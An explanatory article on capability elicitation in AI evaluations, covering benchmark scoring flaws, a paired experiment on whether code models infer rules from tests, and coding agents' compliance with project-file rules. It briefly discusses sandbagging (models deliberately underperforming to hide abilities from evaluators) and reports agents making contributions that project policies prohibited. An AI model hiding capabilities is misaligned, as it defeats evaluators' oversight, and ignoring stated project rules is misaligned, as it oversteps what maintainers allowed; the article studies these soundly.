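# Capability elicitation in AI model evaluations: what a model can do and what it does by default

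## What a model's score measures

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model does on a chosen set of tasks. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI and its risks. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. It matters because a low score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or it may have misread the instructions, refused the task or run in software that hampered it.

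### How a coding evaluation runs

SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks released in 2023, set the pattern for many later coding evaluations. Its tasks come from resolved issues (bug reports and requests for changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change doesn't break behaviour that already worked. The model doesn't see the tests and gets credit only if they all pass.

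A language model on its own only reads and writes text. To edit files and run commands, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and ends the run. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task. The model replies with, for example, a command to open a file. The harness runs the command in a container, an isolated computing environment, and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, which evaluators set in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns or clock time. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents (models working in such a loop), a run ends when the agent submits, uses up 40 turns or passes 600 seconds.

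Small rules in how a benchmark is run can decide a model's score. *Zero2Repo* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects from a written specification. The agent works in a container without the hidden tests and submits by leaving a marker file; exiting without an error does not count as submitting. The evaluation software then copies the agent's working folder into a fresh container with no network connection, adds the hidden tests and runs them. So an agent could write a correct program and still fail because it left no marker file, or because the program depended on a package installed outside the working folder, which was not copied.

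The pass rate is an average over tasks, but benchmarks differ in how they score each task. SWE-bench counts each task as passed or failed. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) scores each coding task by the share of hidden tests that the agent's code passes, then averages those shares. A code change that passes nine out of ten tests scores 0.9 on WorkBuddy Bench but would score 0 on SWE-bench.

All of this assumes that the tests are sound. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, checked every grading environment before any scored run by confirming that the reference solution passed and the unmodified code failed. This check catches broken environments but not overly strict tests, because the reference solution passes those too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of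 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because the audited problems were ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. One hidden test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

### Capability and default behaviour

A model's capability on a kind of task is what it can achieve under favourable conditions, and anyone who claims a capability has to state those conditions. Its default behaviour is what it does under the ordinary prompt and settings, when nobody has tried to get its best performance. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, training and extra computation to bring the model's performance up to its capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute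 (AISI), lists several techniques, including giving the model a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI says the possible gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score that better elicitation would have reached. Readers can't find it in a results table, because the second score is unknown until someone does the better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report model abilities, concludes that if a capability claim omits the elicitation behind it, it is only a claim about one testing configuration.

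Instruction handling, which is whether a model notices, interprets and acts on its instructions, is separate from skill. An agent has the programming skill but fails at instruction handling if it writes a working program without leaving the marker file it was told to create.

Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the behavior on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who cheats and passes, and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It argues that language model researchers mostly use the distinction to explain away good results and rarely to question bad ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a bad result worth questioning. When asked about a character's mistaken belief, a base model, which has not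 been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it has the competence.

Risk assessors want to know a model's capability, because someone who means to misuse it will not stop at the default prompt. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore ties the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the attackers it covers. Someone fixing a bug often cares more about default behaviour, meaning what the agent does with the prompt they would actually type. A benchmark can misjudge that too. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* points out that working programmers let the agent see their tests and tell it to keep going until the tests pass.

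### Two ways to score 54%

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that helps in interpreting a score. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" in a minimal sense, in which an output counts as an attempt at a task if doing that task is the best explanation of the output. They propose a behavioural test: the output should change when the relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when the problem is only reworded. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has not added anything, since it would also answer 57 if asked for 24 + 34.

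Sorting runs into attempts and non-attempts gives a simple identity, useful as an illustration:

score = f·c + (1 − f)·g

A model's score is fc + (1 − f)g, where f is how often the model attempts the task as intended, c is its success rate when it does, and g is its success rate when it doesn't. If g is zero, the score is f × c. Model A attempts 60% of the tasks and succeeds on 90% of those, so it scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Model B attempts 90% and succeeds on 60% of those, so a leaderboard would show the two models tied at 54%.

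The two models need different remedies. Most of A's failures are tasks it never properly attempted, so the evaluator should look for unclear prompts, refusals and harness faults. B already attempts nearly everything but gets much of it wrong, so clearer prompts would help it little. It needs better tools, more computation or further training. Harding and Sharadin sort prompting methods the same way. Worked examples in the prompt help a model attempt the right task, which raises f, while having it reason step by step raises c. They also think that training on human ratings, the usual way to make a model decline harmful requests, mostly lowers f for those requests and leaves c unchanged, which is one reason a risk assessor can learn so little from a refusal.

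A would not necessarily score 90% if it attempted everything, because the evaluator has measured c only on the tasks that A attempted, and those may be easier than the rest. If A would succeed on 30% of the rest, its score would rise to 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. Assuming that the remedy does no harm to performance on tasks already attempted, A's new score could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and B's from 54% to 64%. Harding and Sharadin give a related warning about claims of ability in areas where a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

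The value of g is not always zero either. A model may reproduce a fix it saw in training, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked had memorised the fix or exact wording of at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Weak tests can also pass incomplete work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no others would have scored about 70%, so a score of 80% must include passes on broken tasks.

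Even c is an average, so it may not show how consistently a model succeeds at each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates tasks that a model can no longer do from tasks that it still does on some attempts. A model that attempts ten tasks four times each has a pass rate of 60% if it solves six tasks every time and never solves the others. It can also reach 60% by solving nine of the tasks on two or three attempts each, in which case it can do nearly all of the tasks but none of them reliably.

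Evaluators need experiments to find out which of these quantities is low. Suppose that a long file of coding guidelines says invoice totals must be rounded to the nearest five cents, and that in 50 tasks out of 100 an agent's code rounds to the nearest cent. Either the agent missed the rule or it cannot program that kind of rounding. The evaluator can ask the same model, in a bare prompt, for a function that rounds to five cents. This is a capability control, a condition used only to show that the model can do the task when nothing interferes. The evaluator can also rerun the 100 tasks with the rule repeated in the prompt. This is a paired comparison, which tests the same model on the same tasks under two conditions that differ in one respect. Suppose the model passes the control. If the failures fall from 50 to 5 in the rerun, the position of the rule explains most of them, unless the drop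 is due to chance. If the number of failures hardly changes, the model may have trouble fitting the rounding into a large body of code, which the bare prompt did not test.

### Why failures prove less than successes

If an agent fixes a bug, and luck, memorization and leaked answers cannot explain the fix, then the agent can fix that bug. A hundred failures show only that the agent did not find a solution in those attempts, with that prompt and harness; it may still be able to fix the bug.

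*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning training, reports that after 128 attempts without a success, a model's true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. At a rate of 2.3%, an attacker who can run a thousand attempts and check them automatically would expect 23 successes. The bound holds only for the prompt and settings the evaluator used.

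A single success does not always show that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random and so could, in principle, produce any correct answer. They ask for reliable success before crediting a model with an ability, but allow that for some harmful outputs a single case may be enough to worry about. Luck can plausibly explain one right answer on a multiple-choice test, but it is a poor explanation for a long program that passes thorough tests.

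Researchers dispute whether evaluations can ever show that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that they cannot set upper bounds on ability, because evaluators have no principled way to know when they have elicited a model's best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model without the ability, so behaviour alone gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

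Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic because it requires a bound to hold only for a particular deployment and particular adversaries. If 100 full-time contractors, playing the attacker with the best published techniques, cannot get a dangerous result from a model, a lone attacker with less skill and time probably cannot either. That seems right, but techniques improve, so the developer has to repeat the test, and it can act on a bad result only while the model stays secure on its own servers. The argument also covers only what people can get out of a model. A model that acted against its developers might use abilities that no tester had found. For that case, Redwood Research relies on separate, weaker arguments about whether training would have removed any hidden underperformance.

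### How much help counts

The disagreement stems from a difficulty with the word "can". A model can do a task if it succeeds under some conditions, and those conditions may include help. Taken literally, this definition is far too broad, since almost any model can "fix" a bug when the prompt contains the finished fix. Harding and Sharadin exclude that case with their test for whether a model is attempting the task. If the evaluator changes the bug but leaves the old fix in the prompt, a model that is only copying will produce the same code as before. The test works less well for partial help. An evaluator might name the faulty file, describe the cause, or sketch the repair, and there is no obvious point at which the help becomes the answer.

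The amount of help also affects comparisons between models. HELM, an evaluation framework that Liang and colleagues published in 2022, uses the same prompting strategy for every model and treats prompts as part of what users do. Harding and Sharadin object that one prompt can suit one model and hamper another, and they would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. A fixed prompt is reasonable for comparing default behaviour, but Harding and Sharadin have the better case when the aim is to compare capabilities.

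Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, is the hardest kind of help to classify. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) speaks of elicitation when training makes behaviour that was already within reach more likely, and of creation when it widens what the model can reach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two can start from the same score. They propose to measure how much information the training put into the model:

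EDL = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ − L]

The model trains on the examples one at a time. For each example i, ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on the correct answer just before it learns from that example, and L is the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The sum of the differences ℓᵢ − L is the excess description length, measured in bits or a similar unit. It includes only what carries over to new cases, so on average random labels contribute almost nothing. This matters to a risk assessor because an ability already present in the model may take very little data and computation to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. An ability that has to be taught from scratch takes more of both, and the amount is easier to predict.

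## Code models that can follow a rule but miss it in the tests

A programmer can specify a function for a model in words or with tests, which pair example inputs with the correct outputs. Code models usually do better when the prompt includes some tests. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard Python tasks. On the first try, the models passed 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks without tests in the prompt and 37.2% to 54.7% with them. The gain alone does not show how the tests helped. They may have supplied a requirement missing from the description, or helped the model recall a familiar solution. Because the prompts contained the same tests that graded the code, a model could also have written a program that fits those cases and little else.

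*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around the missing requirement. It combines a paired comparison with a capability control, similar to those suggested above for the invoice-rounding rule, but here the model has to work out the rule from the tests.

### One description, two rules

Liang and colleagues use the example request "Remove duplicates from a list." Given [3, 1, 3, 2], a program could keep the order of first appearance and return [3, 1, 2], or it could sort the values and return [1, 2, 3]. Both satisfy the request. The researchers call these rules A and B and prompt the model once for each. The two prompts have the same description, function name and three example inputs, so only the expected outputs show which rule the user wants. The model writes a program for each prompt, and the researchers run both programs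 on new inputs. For [4, 2, 4, 1], the program written from the A tests should return [4, 2, 1], and the one written from the B tests should return [1, 2, 4].

The main measure is paired rule switching, the share of pairs in which both programs follow their assigned rules. Both must be correct because models have default behaviors that can match one of the rules. For example, a model that ignored the tests and always kept the order of first appearance would pass every time under A tests but fail every time under B tests. It would average 50% accuracy with a switching rate of zero.

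Liang and colleagues wrote 20 such pairs of rules, which they call families. One family asks for the position of the largest value in a list, and its rules differ on whether to return the first or last position when values tie. In another, the rules differ on whether a value equal to a threshold counts as above it. Others concern the rounding of negative quotients, overlapping matches in a text search, and whether a link in a network runs one way or both. Each family comes in six versions with different inputs, which makes 120 pairs. The researchers chose visible inputs on which A and B give different outputs, so a program that follows the wrong rule fails every test in its own prompt. To count as following a rule, a program must return the right output on every one of 30 new inputs that separate the two rules and up to ten more on which they agree.

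*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes an earlier way of pitting two rules against each other. A model is given labelled examples that fit both rules equally well, such as positive reviews that are all of films and negative reviews that are all of restaurants. Test items for which the rules give different answers then show whether the model learned to sort by sentiment or by subject. Neither answer is wrong in that design. Liang and colleagues used examples that determine which rule is correct, so a model that sticks to its preferred rule when the tests require the other has made a mistake.

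Each model also wrote programs from four other prompts: the description alone, the description with the three inputs but no outputs, the description with rule A stated in words, and the description with rule B stated in words. The last two are the capability controls.

All five models have openly available parameters. One is DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and the other four are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. With six prompts, 120 pairs, five models and three runs, the experiment produced 10,800 programs.

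### The gap between words and tests

The table gives the percentage of programs that followed the rule in question, averaged over the three runs. For the "default" columns, the prompt contained only the description. For the "tests" and "told" columns, a program counted only if it followed the rule that the prompt showed in tests or stated.

| Model | Pairs switched | Rule A: default | Rule A: tests | Rule A: told | Rule B: default | Rule B: tests | Rule B: told |
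|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.1 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 68.9 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.1 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 32.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.6 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.8 | 81.4 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The two 27B models wrote a correct program in every run when the rule was stated in words. When they had to infer the rules from tests, one model got both rules in a pair right only 60.6% of the time, and the other 65.8%. The function and the rule were the same in both conditions, so a lack of programming skill cannot explain the failures. The models went wrong between reading the tests and deciding what to write, which is a failure of instruction handling.

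Based on the percentages in the table, Qwen3.8 succeeded on 237 of 360 pairs over three runs and failed on 123. In 107 of the failures, only the program written from B tests was wrong, and in the other 16, only the program written from A tests was. The model follows rule A by default about four times out of five, so the A tests mostly match its default behavior, while the B tests mostly require it to do something different.

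The failures also cluster by rule. Qwen3.8 switched in every run of every version for nine of the 20 families, never switched for three, and switched about half the time for the other eight. The three families where it never switched account for 54 of its 123 failures. Each has six different sets of inputs, so an unlucky choice of examples probably doesn't explain those failures. Qwen3.8's switching rate therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers chose. With only 20 families, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 47.5% to 83.1%, and its lead over Qwen3.6 could easily be due to chance.

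The difference is visible in the code for the duplicate-removal task. In one version, Qwen2.5 answered both test prompts with `list(set(data))`, which removes duplicates but doesn't guarantee the order of the results, so it followed neither rule. With the A tests, Qwen3.6 wrote a loop that tracks which values have already appeared, but it used `sorted(set(data))` with the B tests.

### The same 11.1% for different reasons

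DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 both switched on 11.1% of pairs, but the capability controls show that the two scores do not mean the same thing.

When told the rule, DeepSeek followed A 68.9% of the time and B 43.3% of the time, so it must have got both right on between 12.2% (68.9 + 43.3 − 100) and 43.3% of pairs. From tests, it got both right on 11.1%, just below that range. DeepSeek may be using tests almost as well as plain words and writing many incorrect programs either way. For Qwen2.5, the same calculation gives at least 49.4% when told, so the control leaves a gap of at least 38 points that is not explained by a lack of skill. Qwen3.5 has the widest gap. It would have switched on 88.6% of pairs if tests had worked as well as words, but it switched on only 24.2%.

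DeepSeek may still be able to implement rule B in some of the other 56.7% of cases. The rule was stated in words, and DeepSeek may have missed or misread it. Some of the B rules are easy to program (one is to drop the last chunk of a list if it is too short). The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so another attempt was unlikely to produce a better program. A failed capability control is as ambiguous as any other failure, and an evaluator would have to reword the rule or sample many more programs to learn more.

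### Are the outputs doing the work?

Example inputs can influence the program a model writes even without outputs beside them. A list such as [3, 1, 3, 2] shows that the data arrive unsorted, and that alone might prompt a model to sort them, so Liang and colleagues included the prompt with inputs only. With that prompt, Qwen3.8 followed rule B in 21.1% of cases, compared with 70.3% when the B outputs were added, a rise of 49.2 points. The rise was 42.8 points for Qwen3.6 and 15.0 for DeepSeek, so the larger models do use the expected outputs. Of the cases in which Qwen3.8 would not have followed B from the inputs alone, adding the outputs led it to follow B in roughly 62% (49.2 out of 78.9).

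The researchers ran a similar check on 710 ordinary benchmark tasks, with four prompts for each: the description alone, correct examples, the same inputs without outputs, and the same inputs with wrong outputs. All five models did better with correct outputs than with inputs alone on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, as did Qwen3.8 on HumanEval+, another set of function-writing tasks.

MBPP's task descriptions may leave more for the expected outputs to settle. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports that a model gave the same wrong program every time it was asked on about 11% of MBPP tasks but only 3% of HumanEval tasks. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests required the largest integer. One well-chosen expected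 output would have shown which was meant. The rate was 32% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, but those problems are hard enough that a repeated wrong answer may reflect a lack of skill.

The wrong-output prompt controls for another possibility, that a model benefits from the presence of examples regardless of their content. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in worked examples with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The models were using the examples for the format and range of possible answers, and made little use of which answer went with which input. In the coding version, Liang and colleagues kept each wrong output's data type and confirmed that the reference solution fails it. A drop in accuracy under this prompt is hard to interpret because the wrong outputs contradict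 the description, so a model that fails may have followed the tests or may just have been confused by them. The paired rules avoid this problem because both sets of outputs are legitimate.

Controls that use incorrect tests are also easy to get wrong. In earlier experiments the team shuffled the expected outputs instead of replacing them, and a later audit found that the shuffled prompts still contained all the original tests for 160 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. On LiveCodeBench, shuffling changed the tests for all but nine of the 175 tasks, and Qwen3.6 solved 74 tasks with the correct tests and 78 with the shuffled ones. Two runs of the same model on identical prompts without tests also differed by four, solving 69 and 73 tasks, so the result doesn't show that shuffled tests are better, or even that the outputs make no difference. Because of this variation, the researchers repeated their main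 experiments three times.

### Tests that catch more bugs

If a model learns from the tests in its prompt, better tests should produce better code. Liang and colleagues tested this on 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task they collected faulty programs, mostly by making one small change to the reference solution, such as altering a loop bound or an arithmetic operation. They scored every possible set of three tests by the share of faulty programs that fail at least one test in the set. They then put the highest-scoring set, the lowest-scoring set and a random set into separate prompts, limiting length so that no set had the advantage of being much longer. A check on a second pool of programs, with different kinds of faults, confirmed that the high-scoring sets were better at catching errors, by 30.3 percentage points.

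The models' own code did not measurably improve. The corresponding differences in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 points across the five models, and every interval included zero. A small benefit is still possible, especially since each model wrote only one program per prompt in this experiment.

Two features of the setup make this result less surprising. First, of the 1,236 faulty programs in the second pool, 1,232 were mechanical edits and only four came from models. A test that catches a flipped comparison sign doesn't help a model that would never have flipped it. Second, ordinary benchmark descriptions state most of what the program must do, unlike the deliberately incomplete ones in the paired experiment, so three more examples add less information.

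More important, the models could only read the tests. A test is most useful when there is a program to run it on, because a failure then shows the programmer what to fix. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) studies a loop in which software runs the tests, returns the failures to the model and lets it repair the code. It varied only the instructions for writing the tests and traced the effect on the final code to what the tests contained. The null result from Liang and colleagues is therefore evidence about tests that models read but cannot run, and gives no reason to doubt that strong tests help an agent that can run them.

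### How far the conclusion holds

The central claim about the two 27B models is hard to dispute. They can implement both rules in every pair, but they failed to do so on more than a third of the pairs when working from tests. The serious objections concern why they failed and whether the result extends to other settings and models.

One could argue that three examples do not determine a rule, and that the models are being marked down for guessing differently from the researchers. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) notes that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples and differ on other inputs. A program that turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3] may be sorting the distinct values, or it may be listing the values that occur once and then the values that repeat, in which case it would turn [4, 2, 4, 1] into [2, 1, 4]. A model that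 chose the second rule would satisfy the test it was shown but still be marked wrong.

Underdetermination cannot explain the clearest failures, though. Under B tests, 65.0% of Qwen2.5's programs followed rule A, which contradicts all three outputs in the prompt. In Chan and Cotterell's proposed method, a single contradicting example eliminates a candidate program. They also tested six language models of up to 32 billion parameters and found them overconfident. The program that a model initially rated most probable was correct far less often than the model's probabilities implied. Qwen2.5's programs look like the result of a strong initial preference that survived contrary evidence. For the 27B models, underdetermination may account for some of the failures, most plausibly in the families where they switched on some sets of inputs and not on others. Running each failed program on its three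 visible tests would separate the two explanations, since a program that passes is a reasonable guess and one that fails shows that the model did not use the evidence.

A related and valid complaint is that the comparison is uneven, because a sentence stating the rule contains more information than three examples of it. The gap between 100% and 65.8% therefore reflects both how much attention the models pay to tests and how well they can infer a general rule from cases, which one might reasonably count as a separate ability. Inattention is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that tests in the prompt raised scores even when the prompt told the models not to use them. Another useful control would be to show the model the tests and ask it to state the rule in words. This would distinguish a model that states rule B correctly but then writes a program for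 rule A from one that never identified rule B.

Written rules do not always work better than examples. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) recorded choices that a specification had left open as concrete examples, and used them as constraints when a model generated code. The generated programs matched the recorded example in all 210 cases, and on new inputs the examples never did worse than a general rule in prose. The prose rules failed when their scope was vague and the model had to infer it. Liang and colleagues' rules were complete and precise, which is the best case for written rules, so their result doesn't establish that examples are always a worse way to instruct a model.

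The settings are a more serious limitation. Liang and colleagues turned off "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, in the three Qwen models that have it. They also capped the whole output at 8,192 tokens. According to Qwen's model card, thinking is on by default in Qwen3.8-27B, and Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning. So the 65.8% does not measure the model's default behaviour, and certainly not its best performance. A model that reasons first could work through its draft on the visible inputs and notice that it returns [3, 1, 2] where the test requires [1, 2, 3]. An agent that can run code would find out even sooner, because a program for rule A fails all three B tests.

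There is some evidence that thinking does not reliably fix this problem. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, found that Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt contained one worked example, and that thinking made almost no difference to another model of similar size on four of the tasks. But the models had already nearly mastered many of those tasks, so there was little room to improve. Reasoning seems much more likely to help with inferring a rule from examples and checking it. Until someone repeats the paired experiment with thinking on, the switching rates are best read as results for a single attempt without thinking.

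The last doubt is about model size, which mattered a great deal in older research on examples that conflict with a model's expectations. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with every label reversed, so that positive reviews, for instance, were labelled "negative". Large models learned the reversal and scored worse than chance against the true labels, but small models did not. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models' answers matched the reversed labels only about half the time on two sets of film reviews, as guessing would. (The paper also stresses an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible.) Rule B should be easier to follow than a reversed label because it is a sensible reading of the description.

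That evidence suggests that larger models would switch more often, and the 27B models did switch far more often than the smaller ones. But the models also differ in training, so the study cannot show that size caused the improvement. Qwen3.8-27B performs well at programming by its developer's figures, which give it 90.3% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the 88.8% listed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

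More capable models also tend to settle on one reading. Besides Claude Sonnet 4.5, Richter and Papadakis tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen3 model. When they made MBPP's descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share of tasks on which a model gave the same wrong program every time rose from about 10% to more than 50% in some conditions. They measured what models do with the description alone, so their results show that stronger models also have firm defaults, but not how readily tests would change them. The paired experiment could be used to measure that for any current model, since a full run takes only 720 short programs.

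## Coding agents and the rules in project files

Liang and colleagues gave each model one rule at a time, either as a sentence or as three tests. A working coding agent has to follow dozens of rules, written by several people. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six sources of these rules. The harness comes with default instructions that users usually cannot edit. A developer who builds a product on the agent writes a system prompt, which sets the agent's role and general behaviour. Tool descriptions explain what each tool does and how to call it, and skill descriptions explain when and how to use a reusable procedure. Project files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contain one software project's conventions, such as how to name a branch or run the tests. The last source is the user's request.

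More than 60,000 public repositories (project folders with their version history) include a project file, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). An agent can break a written rule because it never read the file. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on rules that open-source projects set for AI-assisted contributions. In 347 runs without any reminder, the agents opened the policy file 12 times. Reminding them of the policy or quoting it made three of the four more likely to disclose the use of AI, with two reaching disclosure rates of 76% and 77%. But when the policy prohibited the contribution, three agents never refused to make it, even when the prompt quoted the prohibition, so failure to read the file cannot explain those violations.

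### Rules the agent would have kept anyway

An evaluator can mistakenly credit an agent with obeying a rule when it would have behaved the same way without the rule. For example, a project file may require four-space indentation in Python, which most models use by default. An agent that indents correctly may have ignored the file.

In field data, an agent's default behavior can look like compliance with instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from project files against the code that agents had contributed to public repositories. Average compliance was 59.8%, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and instructions that they never followed. Defaults could produce that split, because an agent with fixed habits would follow only the rules that match its habits. Agents could also have missed the "never" group because they didn't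 read the files. Observation alone cannot show whether the instructions had any effect, because nobody saw what the same agents would have done without them.

To build their benchmark, Huang and colleagues assembled a library of 642 narrow rules, drawing on real project files, and placed 302 of them in 60 multi-turn coding tasks, such as fixing a bug in a web service or editing a data-processing script. The agent receives 25 to 35 rules per task, of which 10 to 27 apply to something it has to do. Twelve models available in mid-2026 attempted every task three times, producing 37,616 pass or fail verdicts on 256 rules. Where one missing file would make several rules fail together, the scoring counts a single failure.

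To find the defaults, the researchers reran tasks on nine models with one rule withheld. If at least five of the nine broke the missing rule, it counted as opposing the default. Against-prior accuracy scores a model on the opposing rules only:

AP-Acc(a) = Σ z(a, i, r) / N(a)

Here z(a, i, r) is 1 if model a followed rule r in task i and 0 if it did not. The sum runs over every verdict on an opposing rule, and N(a) is the number of those verdicts. Ordinary accuracy uses the same formula but counts verdicts on all the rules.

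Ordinary accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across the 12 models, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model did worse on the against-prior rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points and by 5.8 on average. The ranking was nearly the same on both measures, with Claude Opus 4.7 first on each and three pairs of adjacent models swapping places.

The 5.8 points understate the effect, because ordinary accuracy includes the opposing rules. If they make up a share w of the verdicts, and a model scores A on them and R on the rest, then:

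ordinary accuracy − A = (1 − w)(R − A)

Opposing rules account for 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, or about 52%. The models' average compliance was 5.8 points lower on opposing rules than on all rules, which implies a gap of about 12 points (5.8 / 0.48) between opposing rules and the others. They followed roughly 72% of the opposing rules and 84% of the others.

Even the 72% includes some runs in which the model would have kept the rule anyway. The benchmark includes a rule if at least five of nine models break it by default, so as many as four may keep it without being told. Suppose a model keeps a certain rule in 30% of runs by default and in 72% when instructed. Out of every 100 runs, the instruction then changed the outcome in at least 42 of the 70 that would have broken the rule, or 60%. Calculating this for a real model requires that model's own default rate, but the benchmark uses the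 majority behavior of nine models. *ReFormBench* (2026), a later test of formatting instructions, uses each model's own default. It first records the model's unconstrained answer to a question and then asks for a format that the answer did not have.

### Are the opposing rules harder to keep?

A model may score lower on opposing rules because it falls back on its habits or because those rules demand more skill. Huang and colleagues ran no capability control, such as stating each rule alone in a short prompt, so their data don't show how many of the 12 points are due to each cause. Some of the failures they describe do involve skill. For example, two agents produced files far longer than a stated limit, and keeping to a length takes planning. In another case, two agents wrote a documentation file that a rule had forbidden, although not writing a file requires no skill.

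The rates across all the rules suggest the same conclusion. Agents broke prohibitions and upper limits in 20.8% of cases, and requirements and lower limits in 23.8%. If lack of skill were the main problem, agents should have broken rules that mostly call for restraint much less often than rules that call for extra work. However, the benchmark's results do not give these rates separately for the opposing rules.

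Other experiments keep the required skill closer to constant. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small language models the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a clearly defined alternative. A model that returns the correct answer to the usual task both times can do that task but has ignored the second instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes passages that contradict established facts and tells the model to answer only from the passage. Finding an answer in a passage should be no harder when the passage is false, so a model that answers from memory has most likely followed a habit. Another of its tests changes the instructions several times within one message, which is both unusual and hard to track. Rules that go against a model's habits therefore vary in difficulty, and an evaluator would need a capability control for each one.

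### How far to trust the verdicts

Software can check whether a file exists or a test command ran, but not easily whether a summary is "concise", so a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues gave 200 of the verdicts to Claude Opus 4.7 for a second opinion. Both judges reached a clear verdict on 116, and they agreed on 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.163. Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 percentage points and raised two others' by 33, though with about ten verdicts per model, these changes are partly noise. Agreement was higher in an earlier comparison with human reviewers, which used a slightly different voting procedure, at 69.0% with a kappa of 0.515.

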